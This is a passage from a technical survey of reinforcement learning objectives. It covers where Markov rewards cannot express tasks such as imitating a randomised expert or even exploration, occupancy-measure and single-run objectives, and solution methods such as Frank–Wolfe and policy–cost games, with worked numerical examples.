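- **An ordering of trajectories:** the designer ranks sequences of steps, for example "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty".

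For each definition, the paper proves that some combination of task and environment has no suitable reward. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The acceptable policies are "always north", "always south", "always east" and "always west". If a reward makes all four optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so a policy that keeps changing direction is optimal too.

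Some tasks need a looser standard, which requires each acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one without requiring the acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy chooses the second action in both states. No reward meets the strict standard, but the designer can meet the looser one by giving the second action a lower reward in each state.

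The paper also gives a test for whether a reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows.

1. Compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy, and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. The return of each policy is then a weighted sum of the unknowns.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and each of the neighbouring policies to fall short by at least ε.
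4. Solve the resulting linear program for the largest possible ε. If it is positive, the solution is a suitable reward. Otherwise none exists.

The test runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any real numbers, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the designer must choose rewards from a fixed, finite list.

The same inequalities rule out the fork's expert, although the paper's definitions don't cover randomised policies. Let R₁ be the return of "always A" and R₀ that of "always B". The expert would need a higher return than both, but its return is 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₀, a weighted average that can't exceed both R₁ and R₀.

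To see how common such failures are, the paper sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. The share with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the environments are tiny and the tasks are random, the results are weak evidence about the goals people actually have, but they show that failures aren't confined to contrived examples.

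When a suitable reward did exist, it worked well. On a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips 35% of the time, a standard learning algorithm trained on the constructed reward soon matched one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from the acceptable ones. But constructing the reward uses complete knowledge of the environment. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

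### Several rewards at once

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, not only make the right policy optimal, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy. They apply this standard to three classes of task.

The first class combines several rewards into one goal. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only when the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the separate returns. This excludes a simple form of coverage. If one reward gives 1 per step in A and another gives 1 per step in B, their returns in the fork are 0.9p and 0.9(1−p). A designer who wants to maximise the lower return will choose p = 0.5, where both equal 0.45. They also show that no single reward can reproduce a ranking by the lowest of several returns, unless one return is the lowest under every policy.

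The second class is risk-averse objectives. A designer might prefer a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total and then averaging. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no second reward has a return equal to the logarithm of the first reward's return. The proof counts every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible, so a designer can sometimes still build the second reward for a particular known environment, such as one shaped like a tree.

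The third class concerns what the agent could do, as in the instruction "always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can penalise the states with no way back, but no single reward penalises the right states in every environment. An occupancy objective doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that stays in a room has the same occupancy whether or not the room has an exit.

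### The independence axiom

The goals of even coverage and matching a mixed expert both violate the independence axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the axiom as a cancellation law. If two gambles use the same coin and pay the same prize on heads, the choice between them should depend only on what they pay on tails.

A coin toss between "always A" and "always B" has higher state entropy than either policy alone, so a coverage objective ranks the coin toss above both. No expected score can reproduce that ranking, because the coin toss's expected score is the average of the two policies' scores and cannot exceed both.

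Matching the expert breaks the axiom in a similar way. The divergence from the expert over states is 0.321 for "always A" and 1.084 for "always B". Under the axioms, a mixture of the two should rank between them, but the 70–30 mixture has a divergence of zero and ranks above both.

The problem may lie with the goals or with the axiom. Bowling and colleagues note that early readers found independence implausible, which made them sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. Subramani and colleagues likewise say that their own examples may be reasonable goals that violate the axioms, or may be unreasonable goals.

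Whether independence is a reasonable requirement for coverage depends largely on how the designer will use the visits. Independence is persuasive when only one branch of a gamble comes true, because what would have happened on heads has no bearing on an agent that got tails. But if the designer pools the data from 100 runs, a coin-tossing agent supplies about 50 visits to each room, while an agent that always goes to A supplies none to B. The pooled data contain both outcomes of the coin toss, and these complement each other, so it is not irrational to prefer the mixture. With only one run, this advantage disappears, which is why some researchers score each run separately.

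### Both tasks as occupancy objectives

Each task can be written in one line as a function of the occupancy, where d is the learner's occupancy and e is the expert's. The third column gives the value in the fork, computed over all four state-action pairs except in the last row, which uses states.

| Goal | Objective | Value in the fork | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | maximise the sum of r × d | constant + gp | 0 or 1, or every p |
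| Imitation | minimise the sum of (d − e)² | 1.64(p − 0.7)² | 0.7 |
| Imitation | minimise KL(d‖e) | p log(p/0.7) + (1−p) log((1−p)/0.3) | 0.7 |
| Exploration | maximise state entropy | 0.325 + 0.9(−p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)) | 0.5 |

Zahavy and colleagues list objectives of all four kinds. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a variant for tasks with a fixed number of steps. This variant keeps a separate occupancy for each step and adds up the squared distances, so the learner has to visit the right states at the right times as well as in the right proportions. The same framework covers safety limits by penalizing the learner for visiting certain states too often.

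The two imitation objectives are convex, meaning their value at a mixture of two occupancies is at most the corresponding weighted average of the two values. Entropy is concave, so maximising it is equivalent to minimising a convex function. The set of achievable occupancies is also convex, so any occupancy that no small change can improve is optimal overall. In a small, fully known environment, a standard convex solver will find such an occupancy.

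### Convex in the occupancy but not in the policy

The guarantee doesn't carry over to the policy. The fork example doesn't show this because the agent makes only one choice. Hazan and colleagues prove that state entropy isn't concave in the policy, using an environment with six states in three levels. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right to one of two middle states, then left or right again to one of three final states. It can reach the central final state from either middle state.

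When γ is close to 1, the agent spends nearly all its discounted time in the final states, so only those matter.

| | Left at the top | Left from the left middle state | Left from the right middle state | Final states (left, centre, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second policy | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |

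Both policies cover the final states evenly, with an entropy of log 3, or 1.099. Averaging their probabilities state by state lowers the entropy to 1.082. This happens because the chance of reaching a final state is a product of two choice probabilities, and the average of two products usually differs from the product of the averages. If the agent instead tosses a coin at the start to pick one policy for the whole run, it averages the occupancies and keeps the even coverage.

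Belomestny and colleagues call this hidden convexity, meaning that the problem is non-convex in the policy but becomes convex after an invertible change of variables from policies to occupancies. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) credits research from 2020 and 2021 with identifying this property for general functions of the occupancy and using it to optimise policies efficiently.

Convexity is less useful in practice with neural networks. Milosevic and Scherf describe the map from a network's parameters to its occupancy as highly non-convex, so results from convex optimisation need not hold even when the objective is convex in the occupancy. Ordinary rewards have the same problem, because the expected return is linear in the occupancy but not in the network's parameters.

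### Adding entropy to the policy

A good defence of fixed rewards against the impossibility proof is that many popular algorithms don't maximise return alone. They add a bonus for acting randomly, equal to a weight α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in each state the agent visits. With this bonus, a fixed reward can make a mixture uniquely optimal.

In the fork only START offers a choice, and it has an occupancy of 0.1. The objective becomes

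constant + gp + 0.1α(−p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)).

Setting the slope to zero gives log(p/(1−p)) = 10g/α. With α = 1, getting p = 0.7 requires g = 0.0847. The designer can achieve this, for example, with a reward of 0.094 for each step in A and zero for every other step. The optimum is unique because the entropy term is strictly concave.

This works well beyond the fork. If the expert takes every action with some positive probability, the designer can set

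r(s,a) = α log(expert's probability of a in s).

The reward and bonus then sum to −α times the average KL divergence between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. This total is zero for the expert's policy and negative for any policy that differs from it in a state the agent visits. In the fork with α = 1, the reward is −0.357 for going to A and −1.204 for going to B, which gives the same slope of 0.0847.

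But the designer had to know 0.7 to calculate 0.094. A 60–40 split would have needed 0.045. Anyone who already has the expert's action probabilities can run them directly, without training. An algorithm can also estimate the reward from recordings, so that nobody needs to know the probability beforehand. But the reward then comes from comparing the learner with the expert, and that comparison defines the task.

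For exploration, the bonus alone, with no reward, gives p = 0.5 and so the highest possible state entropy, but only because exactly one action leads to each room. If a second action at START also led to A, the bonus would make all three actions equally likely. The agent would then go to A two-thirds of the time, and its state entropy would drop to 0.898. A reward can correct for the extra action, but only if the designer knows where each action leads.

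The bonus is also a nonlinear function of the occupancy. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, add both action entropy and state entropy to an ordinary reward and define occupancy as long-run average visits. They prove that the total is concave in the occupancy for any non-negative weights, and that the optimal occupancy is unique when both weights are positive. The probability that the agent takes an action then rises exponentially with how good the action is, as it does in the fork. So a fixed reward with an entropy bonus is already a nonlinear occupancy objective. The reply shows that reward-based algorithms can be adapted to produce mixtures, but the result about rewards without a bonus still holds.

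### Experts who never randomise

All of the mixture examples need random behaviour, so the impossibility result does not apply to experts who never randomise. If the fork's expert always went to A, a reward of 1 for staying in A would make that policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate's construction extends this to any deterministic policy by giving a reward of 0 for the policy's own action in each state and −1 for all the others. When only the return from the starting state counts, policies that differ only in unreached states still tie, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* points out.

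Copying the expert's mixture matters in imitation because the reward is unknown. For any one known reward, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the expert, so someone who just wants the ball thrown can ignore the mixture. A learner that goes to A with probability p falls short of the expert's return by g(0.7 − p), which is a loss if p is below 0.7 and g is positive, or if p is above 0.7 and g is negative. With all rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible loss is |p − 0.7|, so only an exact match guarantees the expert's return under every reward.

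For deterministic experts, the remaining argument is that a per-step reward can be hard to design. In a small environment it's easy, because the designer can assign 0 to each state-action pair in the recordings and −1 to everything else. But with camera images or joint angles, the learner almost never repeats a recorded state exactly, so it gets −1 at almost every step, whether it nearly matches the expert or fails completely. The designer then has to decide what counts as close, which again requires the tolerances and weights used in motion tracking.

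A reward that makes the right policy optimal can also fail to rank the others sensibly. Suppose the fork has a third room, C, and the expert always goes to A. Squared distance from the expert ranks "always B" and "always C" equally, so a reward with the same ranking must assign equal value to going to B or C. It then gives the same score to a learner that splits its visits 50–50 between A and B and to one that goes to A half the time and to B and C a quarter of the time each. Their squared distances over states are 0.41 and 0.30, respectively. Whether that difference matters is debatable, since both learners make the wrong choice equally often.

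An occupancy objective also requires design decisions. Squared distance and KL divergence rank imperfect learners differently, and state entropy depends on what counts as a state. On raw camera images, a flickering light can add as much entropy as a new room. But the designer doesn't have to work out the right split between rooms before training, as they would with a fixed reward and an entropy bonus, where everything else depends on that split.

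## The case for scoring each run separately

An occupancy measure is an average over infinitely many runs. In practice, an agent makes only a few runs, sometimes just one, and none of them may look like the average. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trading strategy. Its owner can run it only once in the real market, so a good average over all the ways the market might have gone doesn't help if that run goes badly. The same applies to a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to work in the real world. The paper proposes scoring the visits made in each run and then averaging the scores.

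### Averaging before or after scoring

Let d be the distribution of visits in one run. Its average over runs, E[d], is the occupancy measure. An occupancy objective is F(E[d]), while a single-run objective is E[F(d)]. The two are equal when F is an ordinary reward, because F is then linear.

For other objectives they can differ, and Jensen's inequality gives the direction. If F is convex,

F(E[d]) ≤ E[F(d)].

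Mutti and colleagues state the inequality for convex functions, which suits costs such as the squared distance from an expert. The average cost of single runs is then at least the cost of the average visits. Entropy is concave, so the inequality reverses, and the average entropy of single runs is at most the entropy of the average visits. In both cases the occupancy objective makes a policy look at least as good as its runs are on average.

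In the fork, every run ends up entirely in A or entirely in B, so the average single-run entropy is 0.325 for every p. No run has the even split's entropy of 0.949, and someone who gets only one run gains nothing from the coin toss.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, use the same three-state environment to prove that the two scores can differ under discounting. They also give a minimum size for the gap. If the designer pools the visits from K runs before scoring them, and F is strongly convex, then

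E[F(pooled visits)] − F(E[d]) ≥ (c/2K) × the sum of the variances of the single-run visits.

Here c measures how strongly F curves. For the sum of squared visits, c is 2 and the two sides are equal. With p = 0.5, the share of time in A is 0.9 in half the runs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.2025. The share in B has the same variance, so the gap is 0.405 for one run, 0.0405 for ten and 0.00405 for a hundred.

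### What the wrong target can cost

Suppose a designer finds the best policy for average visits and then runs it n times. Mutti and colleagues bound how far its expected score falls short of the best possible for n runs. With probability at least 1−δ, the shortfall is at most

4LT √( 2S log(4T/δ) / n ).

T is the number of steps in a run, S is the number of states, and δ is the chance of failure that the proof allows. L limits how quickly the objective F can change, so F(x) and F(y) differ by at most L times the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of any two distributions x and y. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound.

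The bound is very loose. With L = 1, three states, six steps, one run and δ = 0.05, it is about 146, although the entropy of three states can't exceed 1.099. It would take about 17,700 runs to bring the bound below that maximum. Entropy also has no finite L, because its slope grows without limit as a state's share approaches zero, so the theorem strictly covers only smoothed versions of it. The formula shows how fast the problem shrinks as runs accumulate, not whether it is serious at n = 1.

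The paper's experiments give better evidence. They compare the best policy for a single run with the best policy for average visits in three tiny environments, using 1,000 runs for each.

- **Exploration:** with three states and six steps, the single-run policy visited the states equally in every run. The average-visit policy randomised in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.
- **Imitation:** the expert spent a third of its time in one state and two-thirds in another. Over 12 steps, the single-run policy matched this exactly every time, while the average-visit policy sometimes missed.
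- **Risk:** an investor chose between safe and risky assets over five steps, with a score based on the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-run policy adjusted its choices to how the earlier ones had turned out, and performed significantly better.

Mutti and colleagues chose the simplest environments they could, so their results show that the loss occurs but give little evidence of how large it is in larger problems.

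### What memory adds

The single-run policies in these experiments did better because they used memory. The fork can't show this because its agent makes only one choice, but an example with two trips can. An agent starts in a middle state with a room on either side. Its first trip goes left or right at random, whatever the agent does. The agent then returns to the middle and chooses which room to visit on its second trip, which ends the run. The four visits count equally.

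An agent with memory goes to the side it hasn't seen. It spends half its visits in the middle and a quarter on each side, which gives an entropy of 1.040 nats. If it went to the same side twice, the entropy would be 0.693. A memoryless agent can't tell which side it has visited, so it repeats that side at least half the time, whatever probabilities it uses. Its average entropy is therefore at most (1.040 + 0.693)/2 = 0.866.

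| Second trip | Average visits (middle, left, right) | Entropy of average visits | Average single-run entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| Left or right, 50–50 | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.040 | 0.866 |
| Always left | (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) | 0.974 | 0.866 |

The occupancy objective can't distinguish the first two policies, although half of the second policy's runs miss a room entirely. A clock wouldn't help the memoryless agent here, but it would be enough if the agent chose both trips, because the agent could always go left first and right second.

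This is a smaller version of an example from Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*. They prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for single-run entropy, and that the best memoryless policy does strictly worse wherever it has to randomise. Randomising doesn't fully make up for not knowing where the agent has been. In the table, the 50–50 policy has an even chance of making a mistake that lowers the entropy by 0.347 nats, so it loses 0.173 nats on average.

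How much memory an agent needs depends on the environment. In a three-state version of the two rooms, remembering the previous state is enough. In River Swim, a standard test in which one state is hard to reach, policies with and without memory reached that state equally well, but only the policy with memory then evened out its visits to the other states. Any memory shorter than the full run would make that policy perform worse.

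### Rewards on histories

Mutti and colleagues turn a single-run objective back into an ordinary reward by treating the entire history so far as the state. The reward is zero until the last step, when the agent receives F(d), computed from the visits in that run. The expected return therefore equals E[F(d)]. In the two-room example, the agent would receive 1.040 after seeing both rooms and 0.693 after seeing one room twice.

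Standard results about rewards then apply, including the existence of a deterministic optimal policy. The independence axiom also holds again. For example, a coin toss between "always A" and "always B" has a single-run entropy of 0.325, the same as either policy alone. So a defender of rewards can accept single-run coverage as a legitimate goal, provided that the reward may depend on the history. However, no score for histories, including a single-run objective, can make the fork's 70–30 split the only best policy. Unlike objectives based on average visits, single-run objectives can distinguish between individual runs, but they can express fewer rankings of policies.

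The new state space is also very large. Even three states and nine steps allow up to 19,683 sequences of states. Without discounting, the order of the visits doesn't affect the final score, so the agent needs only its current state and its visit counts. Nine visits can be divided among three states in just 55 ways, but the number of possible counts still grows rapidly with the number of states.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) replaces the history with a running table of discounted visits. At time t the agent adds γᵗ to the entry for its current state and action. Each step adds a different amount, so the table usually still identifies the full history, and the number of states doesn't fall. However, the table is easy for a program to update.

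### Why the problem is hard

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that finding the best policy for single-run entropy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses a standard logic problem and the theory of agents that can't fully observe their state. Santos and colleagues give a shorter proof for single-run objectives in general, based on the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target.

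The agent passes through one state for each number and decides whether to include it. The objective is to minimize the squared difference between the sum of the included numbers and the target. A policy can make this difference zero exactly when some subset adds up to the target, so an algorithm that could always find the best policy would also solve subset-sum.

No subset of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 adds up to a target of 7. The best single-run policy includes only the 8, with a cost of 1. An agent scored on average visits can include the 8 in seven-eighths of its runs, which makes the average total 7 and the cost zero. But each run still misses the target by 1 or by 7, and when the runs are scored separately, their average cost is 7. Averaging makes the problem easy because it lets the agent include a fraction of a number.

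Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers can be very large, so this proof alone doesn't show that everyday objectives are hard. Even a valid worst-case result doesn't rule out methods that usually work. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each step, running more simulations for promising actions, and then picks an action. They compared it with the best policy for average visits on nine combinations of task and environment. Tree search had the lower average single-run cost in eight and tied in the ninth. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, the exploration cost was 0.40 with tree search, 0.48 with the best policy for average visits, and 0.51 with random actions.

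Each result averages only ten runs. The search used 4,000 simulations before every step, and it requires a simulator of the environment, which an agent exploring somewhere unknown doesn't have. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli suggest forms of memory that need less computation, such as a short window of recent states or a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step.

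### Long runs

If an agent can always get from any state to any other, then in a long enough run it can get nearly the coverage that other agents reach only on average across runs. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies this setting and scores the average outcome along one run. Cheung proves that no policy's expected single-run score can beat the best long-run average-visit score by more than a constant times D/T, where T is the length of the run and D is the expected length of the hardest trip between two states. The paper's algorithm approaches that best score as T grows.

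The agent still has to keep changing its behaviour. In one of Cheung's examples, several rooms connect only through a central area that gives no reward. Switching rooms too often wastes time in the centre, and switching too rarely leaves the visits uneven. The two losses balance when the number of switches grows like √T, where T is the number of steps, which means roughly 100 switches in 10,000 steps. The loss never shrinks to zero under any fixed memoryless policy.

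Santos and colleagues show that the difference between single-run and average scores can persist in infinitely long runs, contrary to what Mutti and colleagues had suggested. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of an infinite run's weight. In the fork, the agent can never leave the room it chose, so even an undiscounted run of any length covers only one room.

### Risk

When each run has its own score, a designer may care about more than the average score. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may be irreparably damaged on the way to the third. A bold policy usually visits all three rooms but sometimes breaks the robot. A cautious policy alternates between the two safe rooms and gets the same middling score every time.

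They choose between such policies with the entropic risk measure. For a random cost z and a positive number β it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βz)].

The risk is nearly the average cost when β is close to zero, and larger values of β put more weight on the worst outcomes. Suppose the bold policy costs 0 in 90% of runs and 1 in the other 10%, while the cautious policy always costs 0.2. The cautious policy's risk is 0.2 for every β. The bold policy's risk is 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 5, so the bold policy is preferred at β = 1 and the cautious policy at β = 5.

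The paper again tracks running visits and uses a tree search adapted to this measure. It tests exploration on a 10 × 10 grid where some squares can trap the agent, with 128 runs per setting. Increasing β from 0.001 to 1,000 reduced the worst cost from 0.93 to 0.48 but raised the average cost from 0.167 to 0.30. The cautious agent did this by avoiding the difficult squares altogether. In imitation, the worst cost similarly fell from 0.81 to 0.44 while the average rose from 0.106 to 0.192. No earlier method for these nonlinear tasks was available for comparison. On an ordinary reward task, the results closely matched those of an exact method.

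### Imitating the spread of an expert's results

When the expert's own runs differ, scoring each run separately can favor a learner that doesn't copy the expert. Suppose the learner's penalty at the fork is the squared distance between its visits in one run and the expert's average visits (0.1, 0.63, 0.27). The penalty is 0.146 for a run to A and 0.794 for a run to B. A perfect copy of the expert averages 0.340, so a learner that always goes to A does better. The experiment with the one-third to two-thirds expert avoided this problem because a single run could match the target exactly.

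The difficulty comes from comparing one run with an average. It is better to compare the learner's whole distribution of results with the expert's. Matching the occupancy guarantees the expert's expected return, but two drivers with the same average return may take very different risks. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of returns as its objective. This distance is the average amount by which returns would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

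The two-room example shows that a learner can match the expert's occupancy without matching its total reward in each run. Suppose the expert always chooses the unseen side, and each visit to the left room earns a reward of 1. The expert's total is then 1 in every run. A memoryless learner that chooses its second trip 50–50 has the same occupancy and the same average total, but its total is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of total reward is 0.5, and changing the learner's probabilities doesn't reduce it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a gap of at least 0.5 can arise with only three steps, even if the learner knows which step it is on.

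They also show that a policy can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly without remembering the full history, using only the current state, the step number and the reward collected so far. In the example, a learner with a total of 1 after the first trip goes right, and one with a total of 0 goes left. To limit the number of possible totals, their algorithms round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most θ times the number of steps in Wasserstein distance.

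The simpler algorithm, RS-BC, counts how often the expert took each action in each combination of state, step and rounded running total. RS-KT is also given the environment's dynamics, and searches for the policy whose return distribution is closest to the one in the recordings. This search becomes a linear program over occupancies once the state includes the running total. The number of recordings RS-KT needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

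Lazzati and Metelli tested both with experts that used memory, on 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's returns for RS-BC and for ordinary behavioural cloning, which has no memory.

| Recordings | RS-BC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.068 |

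More recordings hardly helped behavioural cloning after the first few hundred, because no memoryless policy could match these experts. With memoryless experts the ranking reversed, and cloning did best, at 0.085 against 0.102 with 20 recordings. Coarse rounding also hurt: with θ = 0.5, RS-KT remained at 0.106 even after 10,000 recordings.

A serious limitation is that both algorithms receive the expert's reward function, which is usually unavailable in imitation learning. For unknown rewards, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of recordings is enough in principle if the learner knows the environment's dynamics, but they have no practical algorithm.

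### When the average is the right target

The best defense of occupancy objectives is that many users pool the data from all of an agent's runs, for example to train it further. In the fork, an agent that tosses a fair coin in every run gets the following average entropy for its pooled visits.

| Runs pooled | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.637 |
| 10 | 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.944 |
| No limit | 0.949 |

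An agent that always goes to A stays at 0.325 however many runs it makes. After ten runs, the coin-tosser is already close to its value under the occupancy objective. The single-run objective ranks the two agents equally, so with that many runs it would be a poor basis for choosing between them.

Which score to use therefore depends on how many runs the user will pool, and that number may differ between training and deployment. A robot can make thousands of practice runs in simulation, with all the data pooled, and then get a single attempt in a real building. Sometimes the choice of score makes no difference. The agent that remembers which room it has seen scores 1.040 in every run and 1.040 on the pooled data, so the only reason to leave out the memory is that it makes the policy harder to find and store.

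## Whether an occupancy objective reduces to ordinary rewards

When users pool the data from many runs, the objective should score the average visits across those runs. But nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, and no fixed reward makes an even split at the fork the only best policy. If the objective is smooth and concave, ordinary algorithms can still reach the optimum when the reward changes during training in a suitable sequence. It is harder to determine how much extra work this takes, since each new reward depends on an estimate of where the agent has been going.

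### The Frank–Wolfe method

In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for optimising a curved function over a flat-sided region. The method replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, finds the corner of the region where the tangent is highest, and moves part of the way towards that corner. Hazan and colleagues applied their method to occupancies. The tangent is linear in the occupancy, so finding the best corner is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Each state's reward is its component of the objective's gradient, which is how fast the objective rises as that state's share of the visits increases.

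1. Start with any policy as the only member of a mixture.
2. Estimate how often the mixture visits each state.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective at those visits and use it as the reward.
4. Run an ordinary algorithm to find a good policy for this reward.
5. Add that policy to the mixture with weight η, multiply the other weights by 1−η, and go back to step 2.

As before, the agent draws one policy from the mixture for each whole run, using these weights.

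For state entropy the gradient is −log d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states get the highest reward. The gradient is infinite for a state with no visits, so the table uses a smoothed version with 0.01 added inside the logarithm. In the table, the fork's agent starts with "always A", and all policies in the mixture have equal weight.

| Mixture | Visits to A and B | Reward in A and B | Best policy for this reward | State entropy |
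|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0 | −0.89, 4.61 | always B | 0.325 |
| A, B | 0.45, 0.45 | −0.20, −0.20 | any | 0.949 |
| A, B, A | 0.6, 0.3 | −0.49, 0.20 | always B | 0.898 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.45, 0.45 | −0.20, −0.20 | any | 0.949 |

Under the first reward, the agent goes to B, and the half-and-half mixture is then optimal. The last policy, "always B", is not optimal on its own, because its entropy is 0.325, the same as the starting policy's. Keeping only the final network after training therefore discards the solution, which is the mixture.

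In the second row, both rooms give the same reward, and the algorithm happened to choose A again, which made coverage worse. Such overshoots shrink as the mixture grows, because each new policy gets less weight. With a constant weight, they stay the same size. If η is 0.1, the mixture passes the halfway point at the seventh addition and then moves back and forth across it, staying within about 0.005 nats of the maximum.

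### What the guarantee costs

The proof by Hazan and colleagues follows the gap between the mixture's score and the best possible score. Each step closes a fraction η of the gap. This is because the objective is concave, so the tangent at the mixture lies above the objective, and the new policy does at least as well on the tangent as the optimal one does. The step also does some damage, because the objective curves away from its tangent. If β limits how sharply it curves, then

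new gap ≤ (1−η) × old gap + η²β.

After enough steps the gap settles at no more than about ηβ, so a more accurate answer needs a smaller η and more iterations. Errors in the planning and in the estimated visits add to the gap but don't build up without limit. To get within ε of the best score, the theorem asks for

(10β/ε) × log(10B/ε) iterations,

where B is a limit on the size of the rewards. Minimising the squared distance from an expert's state occupancy has β = 2 and B = 2. An accuracy of 0.01 then takes about 15,200 iterations, and the formula gives the same number for three states as for three million.

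Entropy has no finite β, since its gradient changes without limit near zero. Hazan and colleagues therefore maximise a smoothed entropy, −Σ d(s) log(d(s) + σ). This differs from the true entropy by at most σ times the number of states S, and its β is 2/σ. A small σ keeps the objective honest but makes it curve sharply. Their choice, σ = ε/(20S), leads to

(400S/ε²) × log(10 log S / ε) iterations.

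For the fork and an accuracy of 0.1 nats, this comes to about 564,000. The fork needs only one addition to the mixture, so the bound is a poor predictor of actual running times. In the paper's experiments, the agents reached most of the accessible states within a small number of iterations.

In an unknown environment the agent also has to collect data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes for entropy is of the order

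S²A/(ε³(1−γ)²) + S³/ε⁶,

with A the number of actions. The first term is the cost of learning the environment well enough to plan, and the second is the cost of estimating the mixture's visits afresh in every iteration. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 8 and the second by 64, so for accurate answers most of the data goes into finding out where the agent has been.

The planning step also has to explore. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and gives all unknown states the largest possible reward. So this algorithm for pure exploration contains a simpler exploration method based on counts. The Frank–Wolfe part then spreads visits over the states that method has found.

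### A game between a policy and a cost

Zahavy and colleagues derive a broader family of algorithms by turning the problem of minimising a convex function f into a two-player game. They start from the fact that a convex curve is, at every point, exactly as high as the highest of its tangent lines.

Take the squared distance from the fork's expert, f = 1.64(p − 0.7)². Its tangent with slope λ has the height

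λ(p − 0.7) − λ²/6.56

at p. For a given p, this height is greatest when λ = 3.28(p − 0.7), and there it equals 1.64(p − 0.7)². So minimising f over p is the same as choosing p to make the height small while an opponent chooses λ to make it large. The opponent's λ acts as a charge for going to A. Once λ is fixed, only the linear part λp depends on the agent, and charging the agent λp is the same as giving it an ordinary reward.

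The general version uses the Fenchel conjugate of f, defined as

f*(λ) = the maximum over d of λ·d − f(d),

where λ now has one entry for each state-action pair and λ·d means the sum of the products λ(s,a)d(s,a). For a convex f without jumps,

f(d) = the maximum over λ of λ·d − f*(λ),

and the original problem becomes

min over d, max over λ, of λ·d − f*(λ).

The policy player chooses the occupancy d, and the cost player chooses the costs λ. The game is linear in d and concave in λ, and both players choose from convex sets, so by the minimax theorem its value is the same whichever player chooses first.

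Training one agent on the best λ fails for the same reason as any other fixed reward: in the example the best λ is zero, so every p costs the same. The players therefore have to keep playing, and the answer is the average of what the policy player does. In each of K rounds:

1. the cost player chooses λ from the occupancies of the earlier rounds;
2. the policy player runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with reward −λ.

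Suppose the cost player always uses the gradient of f at the average occupancy so far, and the agent begins by going to A. The charge is then positive, so the agent goes to B. This brings the average down to 0.5, which is too low, so the charge becomes negative and the agent goes to A twice. Over ten rounds, the agent's choices are A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A. It goes to A in seven of the ten rounds, matching the expert's 70% without ever randomising.

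### Regret and the 1/√K rate

The general proof measures each player by average regret, the difference between the player's average loss and the loss from the best single choice in hindsight. Write L(d,λ) for λ·d − f*(λ), let d̄ and λ̄ be the averages over the K rounds, and let the regrets of the policy and cost players be at most ε_K and δ_K. The policy player's limit gives

average payoff ≤ min over d of L(d,λ̄) + ε_K ≤ best possible f + ε_K.

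The cost player wants the payoff to be large, and its limit gives

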